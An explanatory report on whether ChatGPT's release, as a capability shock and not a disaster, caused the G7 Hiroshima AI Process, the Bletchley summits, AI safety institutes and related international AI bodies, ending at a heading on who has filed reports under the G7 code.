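# ChatGPT's release and the international AI institutions that followed it without a disaster

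## What does it mean to say that international AI bodies formed without a disaster?

Since 2023, governments have set up a few international bodies for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process. Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, and other countries have hosted later summits in the series. Several governments opened AI safety institutes, which are technical offices that test advanced AI models and study their risks, and then linked them in a network. The United Nations convened a scientific panel. Most of this work concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. All of it began after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

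The international AI bodies have no obvious disaster behind them. This departs from a common view of how international institutions arise, in which durable safety rules follow disasters. *Architecture Without an Architect?*, by the legal scholar Chesterman (2026), states that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The standard examples, which come from that essay and from *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), are the United Nations after the Second World War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, international nuclear safety rules after Chernobyl, and the Financial Stability Board after the financial crisis of 2007–08. An institution whose creation people usually credit to a specific disaster is a disaster-born body.

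The main dates run as follows. The one for the UN panel's first meeting is Chesterman's.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, OpenAI's next and stronger model |
| May 2023 | G7 Hiroshima AI Process |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI; UN Global Digital Compact |
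| November 2024 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris |
| December 2025 | New name for the network: International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi |
| July 2026 | First meeting of the UN's International Scientific Panel |

### ChatGPT as a capability shock

ChatGPT answers typed questions and requests in fluent prose. OpenAI put it on a free public web page on 30 November 2022, and millions of people tried it within days. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) collected about 3.8 million tweets about it, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries up to 1 February 2023. They suggest three likely reasons why it caused much more talk than DALL·E, OpenAI's earlier image generator: writing matters in more jobs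 than picture-making does, machine-made text is harder to spot, and Microsoft built the technology into products that people already used. Earlier language models had also mostly reached specialists, through technical papers and restricted interfaces.

Tweets measure the attention of a talkative, technically minded public, not alarm in government ministries. Chesterman does date politicians' serious interest in advanced models to the same moment, but that is a historian's judgement rather than a measurement.

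ChatGPT's launch was a capability shock, a sudden public demonstration of what a technology can do that changes what governments expect of it without itself causing a disaster. GPT-4 was another. No power grid failed and no bank closed because of ChatGPT. Most of the harm people saw in it was future harm that they predicted from what the program could already do.

Unlike a reactor fire, ChatGPT's release also had admirers. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that people with programming and mathematical skills joined the conversation about it early and tended to like the product, while people who write for a living joined later and had more doubts. The general mood became more negative over those weeks mainly because sceptics joined, and much less because early enthusiasts changed their minds. Governments therefore had reason both to want the technology and to fear it. This fits Chesterman's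 description of the Paris summit, which many who attended thought was closer to a trade show for AI than to a meeting about managing it.

### Focusing events, policy windows and warning shots

A focusing event is a sudden event that draws public and official attention to a problem at the same moment. Political scientists developed the concept mostly for disasters, but John Kingdon, who coined the phrase in 1984, used it loosely to include crises, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. ChatGPT's release easily fits his usage.

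Thomas Birkland's 1997 definition is stricter, and ChatGPT is a closer call under it. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) describe it in *During Disaster*, the event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, and the actual or potential harm must fall on a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. Because possible future harm counts, a harmless product launch can meet the harm requirement. The requirement of a definable community is harder to meet, since the dangers people saw in ChatGPT ranged from lost writing jobs to human extinction. The definition does exclude some events. DeLeo and colleagues, Birkland among them, concluded that COVID-19 does not meet it, because the pandemic was not sudden, did not surprise experts and was not confined to one area.

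A focusing event matters because it can open a policy window, a short period in which attention, available proposals and political will coincide and a large change can pass. In Kingdon's model, these three develop separately and only occasionally line up. Signé (2026) stresses in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* that a dramatic event does not open the window by itself. Much also depends on whether the cause is clear and whether organised groups are ready to push for change. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of American school shootings, which repeatedly draw political attention but seldom change the law. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, by contrast, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

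Later theorists whom Signé reviews split the policy window into an agenda window, which gets a proposal considered, and a decision window, which gets it adopted. In one revision of the model, the agenda window produces only a commitment, and the bargaining comes later. That distinction is useful for AI because a summit declaration may be all that an agenda window produces. The theory needs extending here, since Kingdon was explaining decisions inside one government, and an international body needs windows to open in several governments at about the same time.

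People who work on AI risk more often talk of a "warning shot", an event that shows a danger is real but does far less harm than the danger could. A topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, uses the term only for events that are themselves global catastrophes and uses "warning signs" for milder ones. This report uses "warning shot" in the first, looser sense.

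ChatGPT was a poor warning shot by the criteria in *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post whose writers want a halt to frontier development. The post says an effective warning shot happens suddenly, is attributed to AI, turns people against further development, and comes when a policy response is already prepared. ChatGPT's release was sudden, and nobody doubted that AI was responsible, but it caused enthusiasm rather than a backlash.

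A comment under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* relays a more basic objection from the essayist Gwern, who was reacting to the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible has happened yet, observers can disagree about whether an event is an omen or a minor bug. "Capability shock" has a similar weakness. If the only evidence that ChatGPT changed governments' expectations is that they went on to create AI bodies, then saying that the shock caused the bodies explains nothing. The explanation needs separate evidence that expectations changed.

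### What would count against the common view

For the AI bodies to show that a capability shock can do the work of a disaster, three things must hold:

1. No disaster came first.
2. The shock caused the bodies.
3. The bodies are more than declarations.

The absence of a prior disaster is the easiest of these to defend. The closest event in Chesterman's history is the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, over a political consultancy's use of Facebook data, which helped bring everyday AI systems into mainstream debate. Nobody died, and the algorithms involved were quite unlike a frontier model. A defender of the common view could still reply that the AI bodies draw on disasters in other fields. Reformers have repeatedly proposed an "IAEA for AI", and Hiroshima helped motivate the IAEA. That seems right about where some of the ideas came from, but it is a much weaker claim than that AI needed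 a disaster of its own.

Showing that ChatGPT caused these bodies to form is harder than showing that it came first. It requires showing that without ChatGPT they would not have formed, or would have formed much later or been weaker. International work on AI was already under way before the launch. In 2021, UNESCO adopted recommendations on AI ethics and the European Commission proposed its AI Act.

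Most of the disagreement will probably be about whether the bodies are significant. Chesterman knows about Bletchley and the safety institutes and still holds his view. He speaks of "major change", and he treats the AI summits as an example of governments reacting inconsistently. If the bodies produce little more than communiqués, his claim holds and ChatGPT is not an exception to it.

If all three conditions hold, the case refutes the claim that a disaster is necessary, because that claim is universal and one good counterexample is enough. The cause would not matter for this purpose, since a strong body that grew out of years of routine committee work would also refute the claim. The causal condition is needed for the more interesting claim that a shock took the place of a disaster. Chesterman himself partly concedes an exception when he cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals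 that destroy the ozone layer, as proof that swift action is sometimes possible. Wilkinson and colleagues claim only that durable regimes rarely come from foresight alone, and a single case can weaken that claim but not refute it.

The counterexample would also not show that a shock is enough to produce an international body. Testing that would require looking at many startling demonstrations of new technology, including those after which governments did nothing, and counting how often a body followed. ChatGPT is only one case, and bodies are already known to have followed it. The counterexample would also leave open whether a disaster would have produced stronger bodies.

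### From summit to treaty organisation

"International body" covers arrangements that differ a great deal in what governments give up. It helps to picture a ladder.

A summit is the least formal of these arrangements. A single summit is only a conference, but a series can become what Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, call an informal intergovernmental organisation. In such an organisation, representatives senior enough to commit their states meet repeatedly with shared expectations, without a treaty or a permanent secretariat, and at least three states take part. The G7 grew out of a 1975 meeting at Rambouillet that its hosts intended as a one-off. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists three uses of the AI summits: sharing evidence across political divides, giving states an occasion for announcements, and bringing domestic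 rules closer together.

A network of officials ranks one step higher in this ordering because it works between summits. Its members are usually technical staff without authority to make broad political promises. The example in AI is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). In Seoul on 21 May 2024, governments agreed to launch it. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) identifies building scientific consensus as an especially promising job for institutes working together.

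Under a reporting scheme, companies or states answer a common set of questions about their conduct, usually for publication. These schemes usually rely on voluntary commitments, which are published promises that no law or treaty enforces. A standing panel is a group of experts that assesses evidence on a regular schedule. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a possible "Commission on Frontier AI" of this type, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as one model.

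The treaty organisation is at the top. States join it by ratifying a treaty, and it has its own secretariat and headquarters, as the IAEA does. States can also sign a treaty and set up very few institutions under it. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) classes the Montreal Protocol as binding and precise but notes that it delegated hardly any authority to carry out its rules.

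A more formal institution will not necessarily last long or be useful. Vabulas and Snidal counted 149 informal organisations created since 1815 and found them remarkably durable. States also use them for serious matters, with 32 per cent dealing mainly with security, compared with 4 per cent of formal organisations. The list probably overstates the durability of informal organisations somewhat because, as Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge, established groups are easier to find. Even so, the lack of a treaty is weak evidence that an AI body will not last.

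### Testing for durability and substance

Two tests, durability and substance, apply on every rung. A body is durable if it still meets, keeps its members, mandate and funding, and survives a change of government. It has substance if it produces obligations, access or findings that change what governments or AI developers do. An example of access is a public institute being able to test a model before its release.

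Abbott and colleagues grade a rule by whether it is legally binding (obligation), whether it states unambiguously what to do (precision), and whether outsiders have authority to interpret and apply it (delegation). The G7 is in the bottom row of their table, low on all three. But they keep legal form separate from both content and compliance. A non-binding declaration can have exactly the same content as a treaty, and states can ignore either, so substance has to include what states do after they sign.

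| Form | Signs of durability | Signs of substance |
|---|---|---|
| Summit series | New hosts volunteer; the major AI powers keep coming | Participants do what they announced |
| Network of officials | Members keep their staff and budgets after elections | Developers or regulators act on joint test results |
| Reporting scheme | Companies file again in later rounds | Reports reveal new facts, or firms change their practice |
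| Standing panel | Reports appear on schedule; funding continues | Governments use the findings in decisions |
| Treaty organisation | States ratify, pay and stay | Inspections or rulings alter conduct |

Durability and effectiveness don't always go together. A summit may meet every year and change nothing, while a short-lived office may get one dangerous model fixed before release. Durability is harder to judge when an institution changes its name. By 2025, as Chesterman notes, the British and American institutes had both been renamed, and the summit series had replaced "safety" with "action" in its name. A renamed institution has failed to last only if it also lost its mandate. To check, one has to look at what its staff did afterwards.

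## Did ChatGPT cause the new bodies, or were they already coming?

Governments had been negotiating international texts on AI for about four years when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A few of the bodies that came afterwards owe little to the launch and mostly continue that earlier work, but the launch very probably played a larger part in the Bletchley summits and the safety institutes.

### What existed before November 2022

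The earliest of these texts is the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The OECD (2019) reports that an expert group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, officials approved a draft in March, and ministers adopted it in May. In June, leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's, according to Interoperable Europe's *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

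Under the principles, AI should be inclusive, human-centred, fair, transparent, safe and accountable. They have no legal force, and no company has to show anyone a model to comply with them. The original text covered AI in general, with no special provision for general-purpose models, which can do many jobs. When ministers revised it in May 2024, the OECD's head, Mathias Cormann, said in the announcement that the new version would help policymakers keep pace "by addressing general-purpose and generative AI". Generative AI produces text, images or other content.

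The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence took longer, and it came out of the G7. FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, a copy of an official announcement, traces it to 2018, when Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI shortly before that year's G7 summit. G7 leaders acknowledged the plan at Biarritz in August 2019, and the Partnership started in June 2020. GPAI's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) names fourteen countries and the European Union as founders, including the United States and India but not China. The OECD (2020), on agreeing to host the secretariat, described the Partnership's work as research and pilot projects. The Partnership made no rules and had no right to examine anyone's models.

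UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI had the widest backing, since all 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. It isn't binding, and it covers the ethics of AI as a whole. The EU's draft AI Act of April 2021 was the only one of the four that would carry legal penalties if passed. Its rules depended on how a system would be used. A program that screens job applicants would face strict duties because hiring is a sensitive use, but a model with no fixed use didn't fit this scheme well.

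None of the four texts singled out the most capable models as a problem for governments, and most people in government did not see them as one. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, recount that a House of Lords committee in 2018 thought many hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality" and considered the real risks "far more mundane" than superintelligence. In July 2022 the British government was still asking regulators to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". In the United States, Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded 63 federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020 and found that the events and statistics officials cited were overwhelmingly about economic gains and competition with other powers. Officials paid very little attention to events that had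 revealed social or ethical harm.

There were exceptions. A section near the end of Britain's 2021 National AI Strategy proposed work on potentially catastrophic risks. More importantly, in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, the United States restricted China's access to the advanced chips needed to train leading models. So one government had already decided that frontier AI mattered enough for drastic action, but it acted alone, and did so to stay ahead of China rather than to make models safer.

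### Britain's change of course, December 2022 to November 2023

Britain is the best place to look for the launch's effects, because it hosted the first AI safety summit and opened the first safety institute. Ritchie and his co-authors work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and argue for a regulator of frontier developers, so they have a stake in the story. But their chronology includes a fact that complicates the simplest account, that ChatGPT caused the new bodies.

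Rishi Sunak had been prime minister for five weeks when ChatGPT came out, and his AI policy hardly changed over the next four months. In their March 2023 white paper, ministers kept the existing policy of regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself. They were aware of ChatGPT and promised "careful attention" to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which such products run, but judged it "premature to take specific regulatory action".

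This is partly because white papers take a long time to write. In 2021 the previous government had promised this one for 2022, and civil servants had probably written much of it before any of them had used ChatGPT. That doesn't explain the £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, which was a new idea with new money. Its stated aim was to "ensure sovereign capabilities and broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models" and to help make Britain a science and technology superpower by 2030. Officials also spoke of becoming "a global standard bearer for AI safety", but by the government's own description the taskforce was at first largely a programme for developing and adopting the technology.

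The turn towards safety came between late March and June 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit focused on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. The letter also urged policymakers to "dramatically accelerate" work on AI governance, including new regulators and liability rules. Its signatories included Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the British technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth. The Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter in the House of Commons while arguing that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 Lords committee, dismissed the white paper's approach as "toothless exhortation".

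On 30 May another American non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak freely, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three executives had met Sunak that month. Ritchie and colleagues, citing a 2024 news report, write that the executives discussed existential risk with him and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI.

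In June Sunak announced that summit, saying he wanted to make Britain "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". Although he was talking about safety, the ambition he expressed was for Britain's standing. The government also refocused the taskforce on safety and put Hogarth in charge, about three months after he had signed a letter asking the industry to stop.

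In the autumn, officials were more open about their reasons. Just before the summit, Sunak pointed out that only the developers of frontier models were testing them, and said "we should not rely on them marking their own homework". In November the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which would evaluate models "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances". Governments rarely explain what changed their minds, but this stated purpose is fairly good evidence that something had recently surprised the people who set up the institute.

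Even so, Sunak proposed no law, saying Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that Britain shifted its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and its framing as a threat to humanity. Ritchie and colleagues describe a government that took a hands-off approach to regulation throughout 2023 and into 2024. Both accounts can be right, because Sunak changed which problem the government worked on and created a summit and an institute to address it, but left developers' legal duties unchanged.

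Cheung's word "perceived" also helps explain the four-month delay. Millions of people used ChatGPT that winter without concluding that it threatened humanity. Scientists, campaigners and company heads made that argument in the spring, after a stronger model had come out. The launch got the government's attention, but it doesn't seem to have determined what the government would worry about. That worry wasn't permanent. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) recounts how Britain moved away from AI safety in 2025 and joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement.

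### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The EU is a useful comparison because its legislators were already considering an AI bill when ChatGPT was released. In June 2023 the European Parliament added "general-purpose AI systems" to its version of the bill, the AI Act. Under that version, companies providing such systems would have to give information to businesses building products on them, unless the systems had been released as open source.

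Negotiators then went much further and created a separate category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which they at first defined by the amount of computation used in training. The threshold was 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Only a handful of models exceeded it when negotiators proposed it. After what Ritchie and colleagues call a "tumultuous" negotiation between the Commission, Parliament and Council, the Act passed in March 2024 and took effect that August.

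ChatGPT did not cause all of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI. The member states' governments had already put provisions on it into their negotiating position, which the Council adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch and after many months of drafting. Those provisions mostly concerned who should carry the legal duties when one company builds a high-risk product on another company's model. The systemic-risk category rests on a different idea, that regulators should oversee a sufficiently capable model whatever anyone builds on it. Legislators added that category in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been released, and it is the part of the general-purpose rules that most plausibly depended on ChatGPT's release.

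### Did politicians' expectations change?

Parliamentary speeches and surveys offer evidence of ChatGPT's influence that is independent of the new bodies. They are also a more direct source on people in office than the tweets Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected.

*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses automatic language analysis and human reading to examine how speakers framed AI in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly from 2014 to 2024. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four legislatures after ChatGPT's release, and concerns about ethics and regulation drove most of the rise.

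Interest in AI was already growing before ChatGPT. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted mentions of AI and machine learning in parliamentary records and found them still rising in 2020 in the US Congress and the British Parliament, though not in Canada's. A gradual upward trend would have led to more speeches in 2023 even without ChatGPT, but it would not easily explain a steep rise after the same date in four legislatures with such different politics. For international bodies, this shared timing matters more than the size of the rise.

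However, the legislatures discussed different aspects of AI. Suter and colleagues found that American speakers stressed defence, while Singapore's linked AI to innovation and the workforce. Members of the European Parliament concentrated on ethical governance. Swiss speakers said comparatively little, mostly about regulation. Governments that are interested in AI for different reasons can agree to meet far more easily than they can agree on rules.

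Politicians kept talking about AI after 2023, but it remained a small part of parliamentary debate. According to *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which covers 33 parliaments, AI made up 1.06 per cent of substantive speech in 2023, the year of the Bletchley summit, and 1.70 per cent in 2026. Over the same period, the share of AI debate connected with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent.

A speech shows what a politician thinks is worth mentioning, which is not quite the same as what they believe. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked about beliefs directly in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. They put the same questions to 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and to 504 in May and June 2023.

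| View among local US officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all) | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is too big to be sampling error. With about 500 people in each wave, and treating them as random samples, the margin of error on the difference is about six points either way. The answers on AI's long-run effect are even more relevant, because they are direct evidence of changed expectations. In 2022 there were about as many optimists as pessimists, and a year later pessimists outnumbered optimists by more than two to one.

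The survey can't isolate ChatGPT's effect. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences during those twelve months, which also brought GPT-4, the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and chatbots from Microsoft and Google. The second wave also ran in the weeks around the extinction statement, so respondents were reacting to a year of products and warnings together. They had no part in founding international bodies, and most didn't expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years. The survey is good evidence that American politicians became more worried, but only suggestive evidence about ministers in London or Tokyo.

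Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 articles mentioning AI and judged that 74 were really about it. Three readers sorted those 74 by whether the central argument concerned a concrete present risk, a hypothetical or existential one, or no risk. The number of articles jumped from January 2023, mostly because of articles about present risks such as biased police software. Articles about long-term risks increased only modestly.

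Over the whole period the readers put 31 articles in the present-risk group, 11 in the long-term group and 32 in neither. Academics wrote 31 of the 74, more than twice as many as politicians did, and no politician wrote about long-term risk. With so few articles, one writer can shift the totals, and a single mathematician wrote all four of the long-term articles by mathematicians. But if Sweden is any guide, ChatGPT's release could leave a country worried mainly about bias and jobs, so the release alone doesn't explain the focus on frontier models at Bletchley.

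### Who had proposals ready, and who wanted the summit

Some proposals already existed. In 2018 the Lords committee suggested that Britain host a global summit on AI in London by the end of 2019, though its concern was the ethical use of AI rather than frontier risk. Nothing came of it for five years. Then three company heads put a similar idea to Sunak in May 2023, and he announced a summit the following month. Experts deserve some credit for the summit's focus. But the idea of a summit had been available since 2018, so its availability can't explain why one went ahead in 2023 and not in 2019.

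The same goes for Britain's wish for an international role after Brexit, which ministers had expressed repeatedly. In 2018 Theresa May told the Davos conference that she wanted Britain to be the place to come for AI. Her successor Boris Johnson warned the UN General Assembly in 2019 about "pink-eyed terminators", and in 2021 his technology secretary saw a chance to "set the global path for digital regulation". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, sees a desire to outdo other countries as the dominant motive in Britain's industrial policy on AI. National ambition probably explains why the first summit took place in Britain rather than, say, Canada, but it had been present since about 2017, so it doesn't explain by itself why the summit took place in 2023.

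The G7's routine is a stronger rival explanation, at least for the Hiroshima Process. Japan was due to chair the group in 2023 whatever OpenAI did, and the Global Partnership's history shows that G7 governments had discussed AI repeatedly since 2018. They could easily have produced something on AI at Hiroshima without ChatGPT, but they would have been less likely to focus on generative AI. Ulnicane (2024), in *Governance fix?*, counts the Hiroshima Process, the British summit and a set of OECD reports as the first international initiatives specifically about generative AI, and places them in the context of the controversy that followed ChatGPT's launch. EUI's *Frontier AI, power and the public interest* reports that the officials who drove the G7 and British initiatives stressed that frontier AI was bringing humanity to a historical turning point. They drew that argument from the events of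 the previous winter, even though the G7 already had a venue for it.

Industry influence is the hardest factor to separate from the shock of ChatGPT's release. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, use Kingdon's model and treat ChatGPT as a focusing event that further concentrated power in large technology companies. Their later article, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), develops the idea that these firms now occupy several roles at once. Kingdon's policy entrepreneur pushes a favoured proposal when a policy window opens. Big technology companies can also help define the problem, supply the solution and build the product that opens the window.

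The May 2023 meeting with Sunak fits this description well. A sceptic could say that the companies wanted a summit about speculative future dangers that ended in voluntary promises, because the alternative was regulation of the products they were already selling. It's unclear from the evidence how much of this was strategy. Hinton had left his job at Google and had nothing to sell, and the companies' own executives had called attention to a danger that reflected badly on their products. But even if the companies influenced the summit's subject and form, ChatGPT could still have caused it. OpenAI's chief executive was in a position to propose a summit to a prime minister largely because OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier.

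### What would probably have happened without it

If OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, another product would very likely have startled people within about a year, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and rival companies were developing their own chatbots. It is therefore more useful to ask what governments would have done if no AI product had startled the public in 2022 or 2023 and the models had kept improving out of public sight.

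| Body or rules | Already under way in November 2022 | Probable course without a capability shock |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima AI Process | G7 work on AI since 2018 | A passage on AI in the 2023 communiqué; no process on generative AI |
| Bletchley summit series | A dormant proposal from 2018 | No summit on frontier risk |
| AI safety institutes and the Network | Work on technical standards | No such institutes by 2024, and so no network |
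| EU rules on general-purpose models | Provisions in the Council's draft | Rules on sharing information, without the systemic-risk category |
| Council of Europe convention | A negotiating committee | A convention at about the same time |
| UN Global Digital Compact and scientific panel | The UN Secretary-General's 2021 proposal for a compact | The compact; the panel later or not at all |

The case that ChatGPT caused the new bodies is strongest for the safety institutes, which did not grow out of any earlier plan. Before the launch, British policy was to rely on existing regulators, although the Alan Turing Institute had warned that they lacked AI expertise. Nobody in government was preparing an office to test frontier models. Britain built its institute directly from a taskforce it had set up to deal with foundation models after ChatGPT made them famous, and the American institute appeared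 alongside it.

The case that ChatGPT led to the Bletchley summit is almost as strong, though it depends on more people. Sunak was unusually interested in technology and had connections in Silicon Valley. A different prime minister might have let the opportunity pass, as several governments did. The timing also helped. If ChatGPT had come out a year later, preparations for the summit would have run into the British general election of July 2024, which Sunak lost, and the American election that November. On this evidence, ChatGPT's release looks necessary for the summit but clearly wasn't enough by itself.

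It is harder to judge whether ChatGPT caused the Hiroshima Process. The G7 already discussed AI regularly and had a meeting scheduled, so a determined Japanese government could have started some sort of AI initiative in an ordinary year. That initiative would probably have resembled the Global Partnership, which took two years to prepare and then carried out research and pilot projects. In 2023 the G7 moved faster and targeted the companies building the most advanced systems. ChatGPT probably determined the speed and the target, but had less to do with the G7 taking up AI at all.

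ChatGPT's release did little to bring about the Council of Europe's convention. The Council's member states had set up a committee to negotiate it before the launch, after three years of preparatory work. The UN's Global Digital Compact was also already planned, since the Secretary-General had proposed it in September 2021 as an agreement on digital matters generally. The scientific panel is the most uncertain entry in the table. Diplomats had a well-known precedent in the climate panel, and Canada and France had wanted an international panel on AI as early as 2018. Their effort led to the Global Partnership, which had fifteen founding members and no mandate to assess frontier models. That attempt is the best available indication of how far such a proposal would have got without ChatGPT.

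## What did the G7's Hiroshima Process set up, and who uses it?

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) has produced principles, a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, and a questionnaire in which organisations report how they follow the code. The OECD's public list had 60 of these reports by the end of November 2026. Most of the leading American developers have filed at least one, but their reports tend to contain little that the companies had not already published elsewhere.

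### From the summit to the code

G7 leaders started the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, they announced eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers, the National Law Review reported. On 1 December, the G7's digital ministers endorsed a wider package, the Comprehensive Policy Framework. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call it the first AI policy package that G7 leaders had agreed on. The framework has four parts, according to *The Gender Code* (2025): an analysis of the risks and opportunities of generative AI, guiding principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, the code of conduct, and joint projects on tools and good practice.

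The G7 code could build on the OECD's 2019 principles and on a more recent model, the eight voluntary commitments that seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had made to the White House in July 2023. One of the seven, the start-up Inflection AI, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that it welcomed the code for building on those commitments and making them apply "not just in the US but globally".

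### What developers would have to do differently

The table summarises the eleven actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* and compares them with the White House commitments.

| Action | What developers should do | Already promised to the White House? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test for risks before and after release, using outside testers too | Yes |
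| 2 | Watch for flaws and misuse after release, and let outsiders report them | Partly |
| 3 | Publish a report on each significant new model | Yes |
| 4 | Share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities | Yes |
| 5 | Adopt and publish risk management policies | No |
| 6 | Protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and guard against insiders | Yes |
| 7 | Watermark or label AI-generated content | Yes, for sound and images |
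| 8 | Do research on risks | Yes |
| 9 | Apply AI to problems such as climate, health and education | Yes |
| 10 | Help to write and adopt international technical standards | Partly |
| 11 | Manage data quality, and protect personal data and copyright | No |

For a company that had already made the White House commitments, only actions 5 and 11 were mostly new. Action 5 overlapped with a request from the British government, which had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before Bletchley. Several did so in the days before the G7 announcement. Action 11 covers training on copyrighted work, one of the industry's most disputed practices, but the drafters chose soft wording: developers "are encouraged to implement appropriate safeguards".

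Following the code probably required more of companies outside the American group. Fujitsu and the telecommunications firm NTT, both Japanese, had made no commitments to the White House, and both later reported under the code.

Actions 1 and 3 have the most useful detail. Under action 1, developers should look for particular dangers, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Under action 3, they should publish safety evaluation results with each significant release, which anyone can check. Elsewhere, phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where technically feasible" let developers decide how far an action applies. The G7 also declared systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights" unacceptable, but didn't define "substantial" or appoint anyone to rule on it. On Abbott and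 colleagues' scale, the code is low on obligation and delegation and uneven on precision.

### The Friends Group and the questionnaire

In May 2024 Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group to extend the process beyond the G7. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the fullest independent study of the reporting scheme, counts 57 countries and one region in the group. Members support the general aim of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. China has not joined. A Partners Community of 27 international organisations and companies helps the governments and encourages developers to report.

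G7 governments had promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring it. Under Italy's presidency, they asked the OECD to work on this through the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). After a trial that summer, the OECD launched the reporting framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit.

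The 2025 form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. The sections cover how an organisation identifies risks, how it manages them and keeps its systems secure, what it publishes about its models, who is responsible for risk internally, how it labels AI-generated content, what safety research it funds, and what it does for society. Companies must answer some specific questions, such as how they limit access to unreleased model weights and whether they have a programme for detecting insider threats. They can answer many others with a general description of company policy, and the form has no page limit.

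Only organisations in countries that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership, or that adhere to the OECD's AI principles, may take part. This excludes Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. OECD staff check that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. The staff do not verify the substance of the answers, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving false information, acting inconsistently with its own report, or going more than a year without filing a new one.

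### Who has reported

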